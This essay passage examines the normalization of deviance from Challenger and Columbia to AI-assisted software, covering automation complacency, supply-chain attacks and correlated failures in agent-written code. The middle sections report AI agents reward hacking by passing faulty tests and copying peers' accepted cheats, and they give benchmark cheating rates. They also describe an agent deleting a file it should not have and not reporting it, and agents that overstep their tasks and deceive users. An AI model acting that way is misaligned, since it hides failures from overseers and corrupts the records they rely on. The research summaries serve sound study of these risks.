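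Later warnings were easy to explain away. Sometimes the engineers traced the damage to a small cause, such as a piece of lint on a ring, and the next few flights showed no damage, so the problem seemed solved. In January 1985, after three nights at around 20°F (−7°C), a launch produced the worst damage so far. The engineers suspected the cold, but they had no firm evidence and thought such weather unlikely to return. By the middle of that year, every flight had erosion. NASA had introduced a new procedure for positioning the rings, which the engineers knew would make erosion more likely, so damage that would have alarmed them in 1981 now seemed to confirm that they understood the joint.

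The evening before the launch, 34 people at three sites held a two-hour teleconference. The Thiokol engineers recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. Their charts, put together in a hurry, contradicted each other. Some data suggested that the rings would hold at 30°F, while other data showed problems on the warmest launch, at 75°F. Some charts came from earlier presentations that had recommended launching. NASA's engineering norms required quantitative proof, and all but two of the engineers agreed that the analysis was flawed.

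Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center attacked the Thiokol engineers' recommendation not to launch Challenger. The Thiokol group then left the line to confer, and four of its managers reversed the recommendation. When the Marshall managers asked whether anyone had more to say, nobody spoke. The Thiokol engineers did not know that during the break, Marshall's top decision-maker had been listing the people to call to stop the launch.

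Vaughan attributes the decision to launch Challenger to conformity. The participants followed rules that told them to demand hard numbers, challenge weak arguments and respect the chain of command. The rules were meant to prevent launches based on a hunch, but that night they also made a hunch insufficient grounds for cancelling. If she is right, stricter compliance would not have prevented the disaster.

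### Incubation periods and Columbia

Vaughan found a similar pattern in the sociologist Barry Turner's earlier book *Man-made Disasters* (1978), which compared many kinds of disaster. Turner found that they typically had a long "incubation period", during which people ignored or misread signs of danger. This is the human side of Reason's latent faults, since people remain unconcerned while the fault lies dormant.

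In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and made a hole in the left wing's heat protection. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003), foam may have come off on every mission, and it had come off the same part of the tank on about 10% of the flights with visible evidence. A message from the time, reproduced in Human Factors 101's *Space Shuttle Columbia*, said that NASA had seen the same thing on several other flights and that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". The Board concluded that NASA had tolerated the problem "without sufficient engineering justification".

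Columbia is not fully independent confirmation, because it happened at the same agency and Vaughan herself had a hand in the investigation. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that she largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents. But in 1997, six years before Columbia, she had already written that after Challenger NASA fixed the booster, replaced the individuals it held responsible and tightened its decision rules, but left many of the organisational causes alone. The second accident is fairly strong evidence that one disaster and one public inquiry don't cure the problem.

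### The trouble with hindsight

The main criticism of this research is that it starts from disasters and works backwards. Foam may have come off on all of the shuttle's 112 earlier flights, but none of those flights was lost because of it. People at NASA also tolerated many other anomalies that never mattered, and those get little attention. An investigator who knows the outcome can pick out the tolerated anomaly that led to it, but an engineer in 1985 did not have that knowledge.

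Some departures from the rules even make a system safer. John Allspaw, an engineer who studies how software teams handle outages, argues in *Common reverberations of introducing AI* (Allspaw, 2026) that informal workarounds are often the only thing that keeps a system working. A single case can also fit several theories. According to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, the leading explanation of Challenger before Vaughan's book was groupthink, in which an overconfident group suppresses its own doubts.

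Vaughan reconstructed the Challenger decisions in order, from documents written at the time, so that she could see each warning as the engineers saw it. This guards against misjudging the people involved, but it doesn't show how often tolerated deviations end badly, because she chose a case that ended in disaster. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) concede the same about their own cases in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, which draws on Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in all five industries it covered, from rail to healthcare. This suggests that the process is common. To estimate how dangerous it is, researchers would also need to study organisations that tolerated similar deviations and had no accident.

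The theory can still hold despite this criticism, because it doesn't require most tolerated deviations to be harmful. It requires only that people use the same reasoning to accept harmless and dangerous deviations, and so can't tell them apart. A sensible check is whether someone can explain why a deviation is harmless and has tested that explanation under the conditions the system will face. Accepting the deviation is then ordinary engineering, which it isn't when the only evidence is that nothing has happened yet. The O-ring engineers were somewhere in between. They had an explanation, the backup ring, but they had designed and tested the shuttle for extremes of heat rather than cold.

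### How much a run of successes proves

If a system has worked 100 times without failing, its true failure rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, 100 uses would all succeed roughly one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the record can't rule it out at the usual 95% confidence level. In general, the highest failure rate that can't be ruled out is about three divided by the number of uses without a failure. Showing from its record alone that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses would take about 30,000 uses without a failure.

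The Challenger disaster happened on the space shuttle program's 25th mission. The previous 24 had all returned safely, but that record was compatible with a failure rate as high as 12% per mission, at which 24 successes in a row would still occur about 5% of the time (0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.05).

Software builds up a record of successes much faster than shuttles do. A payments library that has handled a million payments without trouble probably fails on fewer than three in a million. But this calculation assumes that future uses will resemble past ones, so past success is weakest as evidence about latent faults. The shortened timeout had always worked because every payment had been processed on an ordinary day, and a million more ordinary payments would not have shown whether it would work during the big sale. Likewise, the shuttle had never flown in cold as severe as the forecast for Challenger.

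### What becomes normal when nobody reads the code

NASA's engineers saw the eroded O-rings firsthand. The maintainers of the payments library never saw a faulty timeout, so they couldn't get used to one, but people can get used to skipping the check.

Suppose a software project requires a maintainer to read every change. In a busy week, one maintainer approves an agent's changes without reading them because the tests have passed, and nothing goes wrong. Others start to do the same. After a year, the project changes the rule to accept such work automatically, citing the year without trouble, so approving changes unread no longer breaks the rules.

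The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argues that organisations are relaxing their safeguards around AI systems and coming to see this as normal because they have suffered no consequences. His main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. Willison (2025) recommended the essay and wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused a headline-grabbing loss.

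Barkett and colleagues make a broader case about AI companies, naming four mechanisms behind past disasters and finding all of them in AI development. Competition puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to wait. Releasing a model without incident seems to validate both the model and the tests it passed. Safety teams may learn things that never reach the people who decide on a release. The companies largely write and run the evaluations that are supposed to restrain them. Most of this is argument by analogy, and it concerns AI developers rather than the hospitals and payment firms that use their products. Still, a firm that buys an AI agent inherits the developer's judgement of how much checking the agent needs.

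Allspaw is closer to everyday use. He takes a six-step pattern from the researchers David Woods and Sidney Dekker, who studied what happens after complex, opaque technology arrives in demanding workplaces:

1. The technology brings new abilities.
2. People expect more of the workers who use it, and it also brings new complications.
3. The workers develop workarounds to cope.
4. Nobody who designed the technology planned for these complications or workarounds.
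5. A situation arises that the workarounds don't cover, and something fails.
6. Because the workarounds had hidden the complications, people at a distance thought all was well, and they blame human error.

In one example, which Allspaw made up, staff use AI to draft notices to customers and check each draft against a mental list of the AI's usual mistakes. After a run of drafts with no serious problem, they edit more lightly and the list gets shorter. Then a notice goes out with a promise the company can't keep. The example shows how the pattern might look, but it isn't evidence of how common the pattern is.

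In this pattern, managers fail to notice the AI's mistakes because workers quietly fix them, which makes the AI look more reliable than it is. Medsker and Virmani (2026) similarly argue in *The accountability vacuum* that systems sold as autonomous typically rely on unseen people to correct their mistakes. A company that judges the AI by the corrected results may decide it doesn't need the people who correct them.

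### How well people check machines

Psychologists studied this problem, which they called automation complacency, long before today's AI. In a laboratory experiment published in 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers perform two flight simulation tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. The volunteers were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about four fifths of these when the system's reliability kept changing, but only about a third when it stayed constant. Volunteers whose only task was monitoring the engines did well, which suggests that the other tasks drew attention away from a machine that seemed predictable.

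A maintainer with forty changes to approve is in a similar position. In the earlier model, 2% of changes carry a latent fault. Careful reading rarely seems to help, because even a reviewer who misses nothing has about a 50% chance of finding no faults in 34 changes (0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.50).

Wrong advice can be worse than no advice. Longterm Wiki's *Automation Bias (AI Systems)*, a secondary summary of the research, reports that doctors' accuracy fell from 92.8% to 23.6% when an AI system guided them wrongly. The figure covers only cases where the AI was wrong, which may be few, and diagnosis differs from code review. But it is relevant to calculations that assume layers of review fail independently. If people mostly accept an AI's mistakes, they will miss most of the faults the AI misses, and adding a reviewer will remove far fewer faults than the reviewer's usual accuracy would suggest.

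Two of the technical debt studies measured a decline in human code review, which is weaker evidence of the same effect. Reviewers may have stopped looking closely, but they may also have had fewer faults to point out or left routine comments to automated reviewers. Counts of reviews and comments can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Agents that copy accepted shortcuts

AI agents increasingly build on other agents' work, so a bad practice could spread without any person getting used to it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each of the 20,111 agents received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test. The instructions forbade writing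 code just to pass the test.

When agents using one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of these agents, 94% cheated when the record contained a cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that saw them in the record went on to cheat.

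*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found that, among agents that cheated, 13.7% of those that had received a message from a rule-breaking peer justified the cheat as common practice, compared with 3.4% of those whose peer stayed silent.

The agents' behaviour only partly resembles the Challenger case, because NASA's engineers drifted over years without breaking a rule, while these agents broke an explicit instruction almost at once. The two cases are more alike in the effect of precedent, since a single accepted cheat affected the agents roughly as the first accepted erosion affected the engineers. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. And in networks of 256 agents, where no submission carried a label, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Vaid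 planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so it isn't clear how often such a chain would start in ordinary work.

### Failures that pass for success

When an agent cheats and passes the check, it also makes the record that people use to decide how much checking they need less accurate. Suppose an agent appears to succeed at all 100 of its tasks but cheated on eight. Its manager would estimate a failure rate below 3%, when the real rate is 8%.

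Cheating rates vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often agents running on 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates as high as 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. Anyone who checked only the free space would have missed the mistake.

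An organisation can't infer its own failure rate from this table. Gray Swan built the scenarios to measure cheating, and a company's actual work may offer far fewer chances to cheat, or more. The estimates are also rough because there are only 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that the 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The tracker doesn't measure how many of the cheats a person would have caught or how much harm the cheating would have done. Cheating is also different from leaving a latent fault. The agent that shortened the timeout followed its instructions, so a model that never cheats could have made the same change.

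The tracker does establish that some widely available models often produce work that looks finished but isn't. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) shows how much this can distort a record. It describes a closer audit of 22 models on a security benchmark, in which 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. The models appeared to pass 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Earlier audits found far less cheating, in 0.3% of the logs in one and 3.4% of the successful runs in another.

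Records from real use can't fill the gap yet. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. A language model classified 3.4% of them as severe. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many uses went well. The collection also omits cheating that users didn't notice. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is smaller and more selective. In 25 of its 44 cases where agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, the agent both overstepped its task and used some form of deception.

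### Reporting near misses

Normalization leads people to treat near misses as evidence of safety, so an obvious remedy is to have people report them to someone who isn't responsible for meeting the schedule. Barkett and colleagues recommend incident reporting for AI, along with independent investigators and a rule that managers must answer safety objections in writing. These proposals follow from their analysis, but Barkett and colleagues don't offer evidence that the proposals would work for AI.

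Aviation's confidential reporting system is the usual evidence that reporting faults makes flying safer. It is only suggestive, because aircraft, training and accident investigation improved over the same decades, and the safety record can't show how much of the gain came from the reports.

Reports alone may not change minds, because people tend to count a near miss as a success. In experiments published in 2008 by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, participants rated a manager whose space mission had escaped failure by luck about as highly as one whose mission had gone well. A useful report therefore has to describe what nearly happened and what prevented it.

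The closest thing to a controlled test of warnings used AI agents rather than people. When Vaid put one cheater in a team, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One honest warning in the team's chat cut that to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated if the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the cheat carried no label. A note from an honest agent made almost no difference when it was left in the record of submissions instead of the chat. These results may not apply to people, but the weaker effect of warnings after acceptance fits Vaughan's view that the first acceptance is the one to prevent.

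For the payments library, a near miss might be a queue at one processor that took two minutes to clear after a small burst of traffic. An engineer there would probably note it and do nothing more. If a dozen processors sent such notes to one place, somebody could see that the slow queues had started after the same update. As in the four-layer example, near misses should far outnumber accidents unless one fault opens every layer at once. A good log would therefore usually contain dozens of near misses before the first accident.

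Organisations can also try to reduce complacency by planting faults so that reviewers encounter them more often. Airport X-ray machines, for example, show screeners images of fake weapons among the real bags. If a software company planted enough harmless faults to raise the share of faulty changes from 2% to 10%, the chance of a careful reviewer reading 34 changes in a row without finding a fault would fall from 50% to about 3%. The company could plant faults for only half its reviewers, then compare how many real faults each half finds.

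## Do many organisations depend on the same components? Evidence from supply-chain attacks

The shortened timeout cost hundreds of shops a day's sales because they all used the same payments library. If one shop had written the code for itself, only that shop would have failed. A collapse requires many organisations to share faults in this way, and supply-chain attacks are some of the clearest evidence of how much they share. In these attacks, someone compromises a component, tool or supplier that many victims rely on, so the number of victims is a rough indication of how far an accidental fault in the same place could spread.

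### How one package reaches thousands of firms

Programmers rarely write a whole program themselves. For common jobs, such as reading dates or compressing files, they download packages of ready-made code from a public registry. The main registry for the JavaScript language is npm, and Python's is PyPI. Together they list about five million packages.

A program's dependencies are the packages it needs in order to work, and most of them have dependencies of their own. If the payments library uses five packages, each of those uses five more, and each of those another five, then a shop that installs the library gets 155 other packages with it (5 + 25 + 125). In practice the total is smaller, because many packages rely on the same few basic ones, which end up in a huge number of programs whose developers never chose them. Markus Zimmermann and colleagues calculated in 2019 that installing an average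 npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

In 2016, a developer removed an 11-line package called left-pad from npm, and developers on thousands of projects could no longer assemble their programs until npm restored it about two hours later. Websites that were already running kept working because they had their own copies.

In the opinion piece *Software is breaking down at a systemic level*, the programmer Jimmy Breck-McKye (2026) argues that free packages saved companies a great deal of work but that "everyone stopped knowing the details". Many of the people who do know the details are unpaid volunteers.

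### Fifty firms with a fault in common

Sharing a component matters even if it makes no firm less reliable. In an invented example, fifty firms each fail on 1% of days. In one version, their failures are independent. In the other, a component they all use fails on one day in 1,000 and makes all fifty fail together. Their separate problems are slightly rarer in this version, so each firm still fails on 1% of days, and about a tenth of its risk comes from the shared component.

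| | Independent failures | A tenth of the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a day | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Days on which no firm fails | 60.5% | 63.5% |
| Days on which all fifty fail | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | about 1 in 1,000 |

A regulator who tracked the average would see no difference, and one who counted days without a failure would think the firms with the shared fault were doing slightly better. The danger might not show up for years, since there is a 37% chance of no joint failure in 1,000 days (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

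When failures are independent, five or more of the fifty firms fail on the same day only about once in 19 years. Plenty of working firms can therefore almost always take over a failed firm's customers or lend it engineers, but no firm can do so on the day when all fifty fail.

The shared part of real firms' risk is hard to estimate from records of ordinary failures, but after an attack, investigators try to identify everyone who had the compromised component.

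### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

SolarWinds sells a program called Orion that organisations use to monitor their networks. Hackers, whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the company's systems in 2019 and hid malicious code in Orion updates from March 2020. SolarWinds signed the updates as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed them.

Nobody noticed the code for about nine months, until the security company FireEye, itself a victim, found it in December 2020 while investigating an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. SolarWinds released a clean version within days, but removing the intruders took much longer. In March 2021 the acting head of the US cybersecurity agency estimated that government networks might need up to 18 months to recover fully.

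The customers had followed security experts' advice by installing updates from a supplier they trusted. Those updates gave the hackers access to thousands of networks, although the hackers broke further into only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

XZ Utils, a set of tools for compressing data, comes with most versions of the Linux operating system. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it in his spare time. From late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful contributions, while other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed him to accept help. Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden back door that could have given whoever controlled it control of affected servers.

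Five weeks later Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and raised the alarm. The new version had reached mainly test and fast-moving editions of Linux, and their distributors withdrew it within days.

Thousands of firms relied on XZ Utils, but having so many users did little to make it safer, because each firm could assume that someone else had checked the code. The same could easily happen when an AI agent changes a popular package.

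### Worms in the npm registry

The Shai-Hulud worms spread through npm without anyone directing each step. When a developer installs an infected package, the worm steals access keys from the developer's machine and uses them to publish infected versions of other packages the developer maintains. The first worm infected more than 500 packages in September 2025, and a second infected more than 700 that November. Developers and security companies spotted both within days, and npm removed the infected versions.

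In May 2026 a variant hit TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites. TanStack's own *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026) reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, and that an outside researcher spotted them within 20 minutes. InfoQ (2026) reports that the early detection allowed TanStack to withdraw them quickly, but by then the worm had begun to spread. Strobes (2026) puts the wider total at 170 packages.

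Recovery took much longer than detection. The attack reached Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, on 11 May, but outside investigators did not start work on its systems until 1 June. They found no sign that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana Labs delivers to users. Removing an infected package doesn't undo the theft of keys, so *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (Trent, 2026) advises developers to treat any machine that installed one as already breached. In another 2026 wave, which affected 323 packages, the malware could steal keys even if a developer cancelled the installation partway through.

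People have contained each wave, but the attacks have continued. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* describes a larger variant from August 2026. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) reports another compromise in October.

A worm combines a common cause with a cascade, because every infected package carries the same code and any keys it steals can be used to infect more packages. An accidental fault reaches only the programs that use the faulty package, directly or through other packages.

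### PHP2Shell

PHP2Shell is the closest of these cases to a hidden accidental fault, because nobody planted the flaws behind it. PHP, a programming language, runs on about 70% of the world's websites, according to CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug*. Two mistakes in how PHP manages memory could let an attacker run code on almost any server that used it. Breck-McKye writes that PHP had contained such mistakes for more than a decade.

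Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August 2026 with the help of an OpenAI model, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Researchers at Wiz, Google's security company, independently found both flaws a few weeks later, also with AI. Calif used only generally available models, and said that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model.

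One of the flaws was not entirely unnoticed. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, traces it back to a security audit in 2024. PHP's security team could not agree on a repair because each option might break other software or cause new problems. Because nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, the work stalled and restarted over many months. Like NASA's engineers with the eroded O-rings, the team had an anomaly but no proof that it was dangerous.

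PHP released emergency fixes on 21 October. Over the previous two days, operators around the world had taken sites offline, as European and British cybersecurity agencies had advised. These shutdowns were precautions, and *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they do not show that anyone had hacked the sites. However, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts to use the flaws before the fixes came out. OffSeq, a threat-tracking site, later listed confirmed break-ins and said that millions of servers still lacked the fixes. Most of the sites taken offline could return once their operators installed the fixes, but it is harder to say when the episode ended, or whether it has.

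The sites went down together because people had learned of the flaws, not because the flaws had caused a failure. When a component is this widely used, even repairing it can interrupt many services at once.

PHP2Shell is also evidence that AI can remove latent faults that people wrote. The audit was part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. In its first week, engineers working with AI models found hundreds of bugs across 19 open-source projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Finding bugs faster helps only if someone can also fix them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that maintainers have to sort through more reports in the same limited time, and Sandle's *PHP2Shell exposes cybersecurity’s new AI paradox* (2026) suggests that fixing bugs is becoming harder than finding them. The flaw from the 2024 audit supports this, since it was known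 for more than two years without being fixed.

### Packages that AI models invent

None of these attacks depended on mistakes in AI-written code. But AI models sometimes suggest that a developer install a package that doesn't exist, and attackers can turn this mistake into a supply-chain attack. Usually the installation fails and the developer notices. But if an attacker has registered a malicious package under the invented name, the installation succeeds.

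*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens. The researchers gave 16 models programming tasks based on questions from the forum Stack Overflow and descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. The researchers collected package names from any installation commands in the code and by asking each model which packages the task and the code required. They then checked the names against lists of every package on PyPI and npm.

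Of 2.23 million package names the models gave, 19.7% did not exist. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the names they gave, and open-source models 21.7%. Altogether, the models invented 205,474 different names. When the researchers repeated 500 of the prompts ten times each, 43% of the invented names came back every time and 39% never did. The recurring names are the ones useful to an attacker, who can find them by asking the model the same questions.

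These rates don't measure how often developers install the wrong package. Only 7% of the outputs contained an installation command, and many names came from the follow-up questions. The models are also several years old.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test in April 2026 with the same prompts and five models released in the previous seven months. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they gave, about the same as the commercial models of 2024. The open-weight model did no worse than the others. Churilov did not test agents that can look packages up, and companies have since released stronger models.

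Looking up package names does help. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that they invented about 25% of Python package names by default but 11.5% when they could retrieve package information first. *PackMonitor* (2026) checks names while the model is writing and blocks those that don't exist.

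Such a check will approve a name once an attacker has registered it. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) found that half of the suspicious names their detector flagged already belonged to real packages, which were low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

Attackers seem to have made little use of invented names so far. People registered 25 of the 2,282 names in Churilov's data within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware, though Churilov did not inspect most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

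Churilov had accidentally made public a list of names that all five models invented, which allowed a comparison with unpublished names. People registered about 1% of each group, but the published list was so short that the comparison could have detected only a large effect. An attacker who registered one name from that list could reach users of several AI companies. These results do not show whether different models also share less visible mistakes.

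Invented package names are weaker evidence of accumulation than they first appear. If the package doesn't exist, the installation fails, and a developer or an agent will usually correct the mistake straight away. The mistake becomes a latent fault only when someone else publishes a package under the invented name.

### What an attacker adds

Attackers look for components that reach many victims and choose when to act, whereas an accidental fault causes widespread failure only if something triggers it in many places at once. The PHP flaws existed for years on a large share of the world's websites, but ordinary traffic did not bring those sites down together. It took someone looking for a way to misuse the flaws. The attacks therefore show that many organisations are exposed to the same faults, but they are weak evidence of how often an accident would affect them all on the same day.

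Attacks can understate the danger of shared components, because attackers may choose to harm only some of the organisations they reach, while an accidental fault would not be selective. The SolarWinds hackers went on to exploit fewer than 1% of the customers who had installed their code, because they wanted to spy on particular targets and stay undetected for longer.

An update can also trigger simultaneous failures without an attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks. The computers failed together because they all received the file within about an hour of each other. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand, and it took about six days to get 97% of the affected computers running again. The outage is better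 evidence of shared accidental failure than any of the attacks. But the fault was quickly exposed, and the failure was so obvious that engineers started work on it immediately.

People contained all of these incidents, at least in the sense that essential services kept running or soon came back. As in the payments outage, everything the repairers relied on still worked. These incidents are good evidence that sharing a component is not enough to cause collapse. They are weaker evidence about what an attacker intent on destruction could do, since the SolarWinds hackers wanted secrets and the worms mostly collected access keys.

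Luck also played a part. If Freund had ignored a half-second delay, the back door in XZ Utils would probably have spread from test versions of Linux to the stable versions that most companies use. Investigators would then have had to search far more servers without knowing which ones the attacker had used.

AI could increase or reduce the number of components that organisations share. Spracklen and colleagues found that models which invented fewer package names also tended to use a smaller set of packages, and they suggest limiting models to well-known ones. That would reduce the risk from invented names but make more firms depend on the same components. But AI also makes it easier to write a small function than to import a package for it, so firms might need fewer packages. They would then share less code, but perhaps no fewer mistakes if the same few models wrote it.

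### Signatures, inventories and waiting

A signed build comes with a cryptographic record of who produced a package and how. This protects users if someone swaps the package on its way to them, but not if the attacker gets into the process before the signing. SolarWinds signed the malicious updates itself, and the malicious TanStack packages passed checks on their origin. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that ten malicious versions of another package also passed. A signature on the payments library would not have exposed the two-second timeout, because the library's real maintainers released it.

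A component inventory lists every package in a piece of software, including the dependencies of dependencies, and can save days of searching in an emergency. OffSeq's list of PHP2Shell break-ins includes network security devices from Palo Alto Networks, and a company with such devices might not have known that they used PHP.

But an inventory lists names and versions, not faults, so somebody has to know which versions are bad. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) describes eight malicious packages that passed 40,000 downloads while public warnings did not cover some of them.

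Inventories would be more useful for studying how unnoticed failures accumulate if regulators combined them. A regulator with the inventories of every bank, hospital and power company in a country could work out which package failures would stop the largest number of essential services, and have engineers test those packages first. The combined list would also help attackers choose targets, so the regulator would have to guard it closely.

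Organisations can also wait before installing an update, so that others find the problems first. How well this works depends on how long a problem stays hidden.

| Case | Time from release to discovery | Effect of waiting a week |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack, May 2026 | 20 minutes | Avoids the malicious versions |
| XZ Utils | Five weeks | None, though stable versions of Linux wait for months and escaped |
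| SolarWinds | About nine months | None |
| PHP2Shell | Years | None against the flaws, and another week of exposure after the fix |
| Shortened timeout (invented) | Months, until the big sale | None |

Waiting to install updates works well against worms because security companies scan new packages within minutes, whether or not anyone installs them. Staggering updates helps with faults that show up in use. If the fifty firms update in five groups of ten, a week apart, a fault that appears within a few days reaches only the first ten. Staggering doesn't help with a fault triggered by a rare condition, because all fifty will have installed the update before the condition occurs.

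Waiting also conflicts with the need to fix known flaws quickly. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports that when a critical flaw in WordPress, the popular website software, was fixed in July 2026, the release notes mentioned forced automatic updates. The best compromise is probably for a firm to delay ordinary updates and install security fixes immediately. But then every firm runs the same new code on the same day, after little testing, and a mistake in that code could reach them all.

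## Do different AI systems make the same mistakes?

A shop can keep a second payments library, written by different people, in case the first has a fault, and a software company can have a second AI model check its coding agent's work. Both precautions assume the second system will usually get right what the first gets wrong. Computer scientists tested a version of this assumption on human programmers forty years ago.

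### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, at least two fail on only about three inputs in a million. By the mid-1980s, engineers had put pairs of separately written programs into the wing controls of an Airbus airliner and into Swedish railway signalling.

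In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program analysed simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

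Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly under 1% of inputs. But there were 1,255 inputs on which two or more versions failed, and their statistics imply only about 126 if failures were independent. Eight versions failed at once on two of the inputs.

About half of the faults involved more than one version. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its results. Students at both universities made the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. They also suggested that testing may catch one person's unusual mistake more easily than a common misconception. If so, shared faults are overrepresented among those that remain after testing.

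Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson had tested only one short program, and they thought that several versions might still be more reliable than one, though less reliable than the theory predicted.

### Forty-eight versions by coding agents

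Cost used to limit N-version programming, because N versions cost around N times as much as one (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). AI has made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages in total. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million random inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

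Many of the failures came from checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from several companies made this mistake, in all three languages.

Voting still helped, since single programs failed 387 times on average and groups of three that decided by majority failed 131 times. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of the failures by single programs. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that one program. Voting can't remove a mistake that two of the three programs share, because those two outvote the one that is right.

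*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Campos, 2026) reports a broader test of twelve models on 224 coding problems, which also found that failures were not independent. Programs from the same model were very similar, and using different models helped only partly.

### When every firm chooses the best tool

Even a tool that improves on what it replaces can cause problems if everyone adopts it. Researchers call this shared reliance "algorithmic monoculture", and *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) modelled it mathematically. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes the result, a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still produce worse results overall than less accurate but independent judgements.

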